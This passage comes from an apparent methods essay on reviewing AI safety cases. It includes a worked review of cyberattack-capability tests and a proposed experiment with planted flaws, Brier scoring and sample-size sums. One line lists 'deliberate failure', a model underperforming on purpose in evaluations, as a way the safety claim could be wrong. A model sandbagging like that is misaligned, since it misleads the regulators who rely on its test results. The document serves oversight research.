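| Case for safety | Forty failures out of forty, even after extra training. But every test asked the model to complete a whole attack alone. There is nothing about skilled attackers who need help with one step. |
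| Case against safety | The forty tests use only six different networks, so they are worth less than they seem. Given one step of an attack on a software update, the model succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts. The CrowdStrike accident shows that one bad update can do billions of dollars in damage. The critics never completed an attack. |
| Missing arguments | With six months, the critics' case would probably be slightly stronger. The developer has not answered the 3-in-20 result and may say that existing tools do as well. |
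| Probabilities | Claim right: 92%. Claim wrong: 3% for better software, 7% for the skilled attacker, 1% for deliberate failure, 2% for something nobody has listed, so 13%. The total is 105%. My 92% came from the forty failures, which say little about skilled attackers. Revised to 87% and 13%. |
| After discussion | A colleague showed that free tools manage the same step more often than the model does. Chance that the claim is wrong: 8%. |

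One of the reviewer's two colleagues moved from 3% to 4% and the other from 20% to 12%, so the median is 8%. The panel does not approve the release yet. It asks for a test in which skilled people attempt the attack with and without the model, because most of the remaining doubt is about whether the model helps them.

The example also shows how the procedure could make reviewers too cautious. The reviewer gave 2% to dangers that nobody had listed, which uses up the panel's whole allowance before anyone considers a specific threat. People may find it hard to choose sensibly between 2% and 0.2% for something they can't describe, and they may add another percentage point for each extra line on the form. A regulator that adopted the procedure without checking for this could reject nearly everything.

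### When nobody has written a counter-case

A reviewer with only the safety case can still complete the other steps, perhaps in an extra hour or two. They would list routes to harm before reading, then say whether a competent critic's argument would be weaker or stronger than the developer's. Finally, they would write down the most likely way the developer's argument could be wrong and what evidence would reveal it. Writing down such reasons helped people answering general-knowledge questions but did not help practicing lawyers, so a regulator shouldn't expect too much from it.

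The form could use a "premortem", in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. *The premortem* describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. Imagining failure lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. But lower confidence is not necessarily more accurate, and the premortem may not uncover more problems. *Improving Planning* reports an experiment with 72 people in which a premortem produced about as many reasons for failure as asking for the worst case.

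If the panel can spare someone for a day, that person could write a short list of objections to the safety case. Many practitioners already know how to do this. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 12 of the 19 participants described challenging a case with arguments against it.

AI models can also write objections with little effort. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 objections that a model wrote about two industrial systems, a car's adaptive cruise control and the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Human reviewers scored the parts of each objection from 0 to 2, with 2 for parts that were specific and reasonable. A specific, reasonable objection can still be unimportant, and reviewers who see only weak objections may trust the safety case more. Someone who knows the system should therefore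 choose which objections the panel reads.

### Why the procedure needs testing

Engineers have used safety cases for decades without finding out how well they work. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) found almost no research on the question. The main study of effectiveness relied on existing literature and interviews, and the paper describes reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". It does not conclude that safety cases fail, and it notes that engineers know just as little about most other safety activities.

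No published experiment seems to have yet given human reviewers the same safety case in different formats and compared their judgments. *LLMs as Judges* studies AI models as reviewers, and an experiment by Hobbs was about the arguments that authors write.

An older experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004), comes closer. Its 22 participants, employees of a research company, each read an article about either American health care or the future of the Saudi monarchy. Both articles seemed reasonable but had serious gaps and ignored obvious objections. After rating the argument, participants broke it into Toulmin's parts, including a box for rebuttals, and rated it again. Ratings of the health care argument fell by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, while ratings of the Saudi one did not reliably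 change. The sample was small, and without a control group, the drop might have come from simply reading the article again.

Sensible ideas for improving reviews often fail when tested. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomized trials with 616 journal reviewers and found that training did not improve their reports, though results varied considerably between trials. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using a structured tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. Because the reviewers, training and tool all differed from the usual process, it isn't clear which of them helped.

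Habli and colleagues would prefer experiments to case studies but think experiments are rarely practical, partly because no company will pay to do its safety work twice. An experiment on reviewers avoids most of that cost, since only the reading has to be repeated. Habli and colleagues also recommend testing rival explanations against each other. Reviewers might miss flaws because nobody argued the other side or because they were in a hurry, and a good experiment would distinguish between these two causes.

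### Safety cases with planted flaws

Researchers could start with eight short safety cases for invented AI systems. Outside experts would look for flaws, and the researchers would fix any they found. The researchers would then copy each case and plant one serious flaw in the copy. The flaw would be an omitted hazard, a set of tests that share a weakness, or a conclusion that does not follow from good evidence. Each reviewer would see only one version of a case.

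Planting flaws solves the problem Damaska saw in the courtroom experiments, because the researchers know the right answer. They would ask reviewers whether the argument has a serious flaw rather than whether an imaginary model is safe, since they can check only the first answer.

Medical journals have already tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which 607 reviewers received papers with nine major planted errors and found an average of 2.6 of them. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages between 2.58 and 3.0 for the three papers in the study. Safety reviewers might do better or worse, but they would probably have room to improve.

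The researchers would randomly assign each reviewer to one of four formats.

| Format | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | The safety case |
| Extra time | The safety case, as many hours as in the full format, and a reminder to be skeptical |
| Short | The safety case and the questions from the cheaper version |
| Full | The safety case, a counter-case, and the first four steps of the procedure |

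The people who write the counter-cases must not know which safety cases have planted flaws, and they need the same time and information for each. If the experimenters wrote the flaw into the counter-case themselves, they would only learn that reviewers can recognize a flaw when it is pointed out to them. These writers will miss some flaws and object to some sound arguments, as real critics would.

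The experiment would measure how many planted flaws the reviewers found, how many sound cases they called seriously flawed, how long they took, and how well their probability estimates matched the truth. To count as finding a flaw, a reviewer would have to describe it. Two assessors who didn't know which format the reviewer had used would decide whether the description matched the planted flaw. Reviewers would make their judgments privately, so the value of discussion would need a separate test.

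### Scoring the probabilities

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which Wintle and colleagues also used. For each case, the researchers subtract what happened (1 if there was a flaw, 0 if there wasn't) from the probability that the reviewer gave, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

BS = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of cases, *f* is the stated probability of a flaw and *o* is the outcome. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows two invented reviewers.

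| Case | Reviewer A's probability of a flaw | Squared error | Reviewer B's probability of a flaw | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Sound | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Flawed | 10% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Flawed | 70% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Average | 22.5% | 0.226 | 47.5% | 0.083 |

Reviewer A scores much worse than Reviewer B, almost entirely because A judged one flawed case very likely to be sound. B was less sure about the sound cases, but this worsened B's score only slightly.

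The Brier score is poor at detecting the most important error in a safety review, which is underestimating the chance of a serious flaw. Suppose 10% of safety cases have a serious flaw. A reviewer who gives every case a 10% chance of a flaw scores 0.090 on average, and one who gives every case 1% scores 0.098. Their scores are almost the same, even though the second reviewer is wrong by a factor of ten and would approve models that the first would reject. The researchers should therefore also compare the average stated probability with the share of cases that had flaws. In the table, A's average is 27.5 percentage points too low and B's is 2.5 too low.

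For that comparison to be fair, all reviewers should know that half the cases are flawed. Otherwise a low average might only mean they had underestimated how many were flawed. If the ordinary safety case still pulls their average well below 50%, its one-sidedness is a likely reason, and the counter-case should bring the average back up.

Wintle and colleagues found that a person's Brier score is unstable with fewer than 20 questions. Few people will review 20 safety cases for an experiment, so the test would have to compare groups of reviewers rather than individuals.

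### How many reviewers

Suppose reviewers find 40% of the planted flaws with the ordinary format, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60% with the full one. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (in either direction) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of reviewers per group:

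*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 0.5 is the average of the two detection rates. The calculation assumes that each reviewer judges one flawed case, so testing four formats would take 388 reviewers.

Fewer people would be enough if each judged several cases, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so four judgments from one reviewer are worth less than one each from four reviewers. If the correlation between a person's judgments is 0.2 and each person judges four flawed cases, the number per group is

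97 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 ≈ 39

That makes 156 reviewers. Finding that many people who know both AI and safety engineering would be hard, so the researchers might start with graduate students and repeat the main comparison with a smaller group of professionals.

Detecting an increase in false alarms would take a much larger experiment. If each reviewer makes one judgment, the researchers would need about 686 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of sound cases that reviewers call flawed. A study large enough to show that the full format catches more flaws could therefore miss a real increase in false alarms. How much that increase matters depends on the harm a missed flaw would do, so the researchers should report the range of increases consistent with their data.

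### Results that would count against the concern

The worry about one-sided safety cases would look mostly mistaken if reviewers using the ordinary format gave probabilities that averaged close to 50% and found as many flaws as reviewers using the full format. That result would mean the ordinary-format reviewers were already correcting for the missing side.

If the extra-time group did as well as the full group, hurried reading would be the more likely problem. A regulator could then spend money on more reviewers instead of counter-cases.

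The full format might also raise the share of flaws found from 40% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 20% to 40%. In that case, it probably made reviewers more suspicious of everything without making them much better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The ordinary format might still have left reviewers overconfident, but a regulator could get a similar correction by setting a stricter threshold, without the extra work of counter-cases.

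The trial could find no difference between the groups even if counter-cases help reviewers. With 97 reviewers per group, the margin of error on the difference in flaws found is about 14 percentage points, so a result of zero would be compatible with a gain that most regulators would want. The critics might also have missed most of the planted flaws, in which case the result would reflect their performance more than the reviewers'. The researchers should therefore record which flaws each counter-case identified. The strongest evidence against the concern about bias would be that the critics found most of the flaws and the reviewers who never saw the critics' work found them too.
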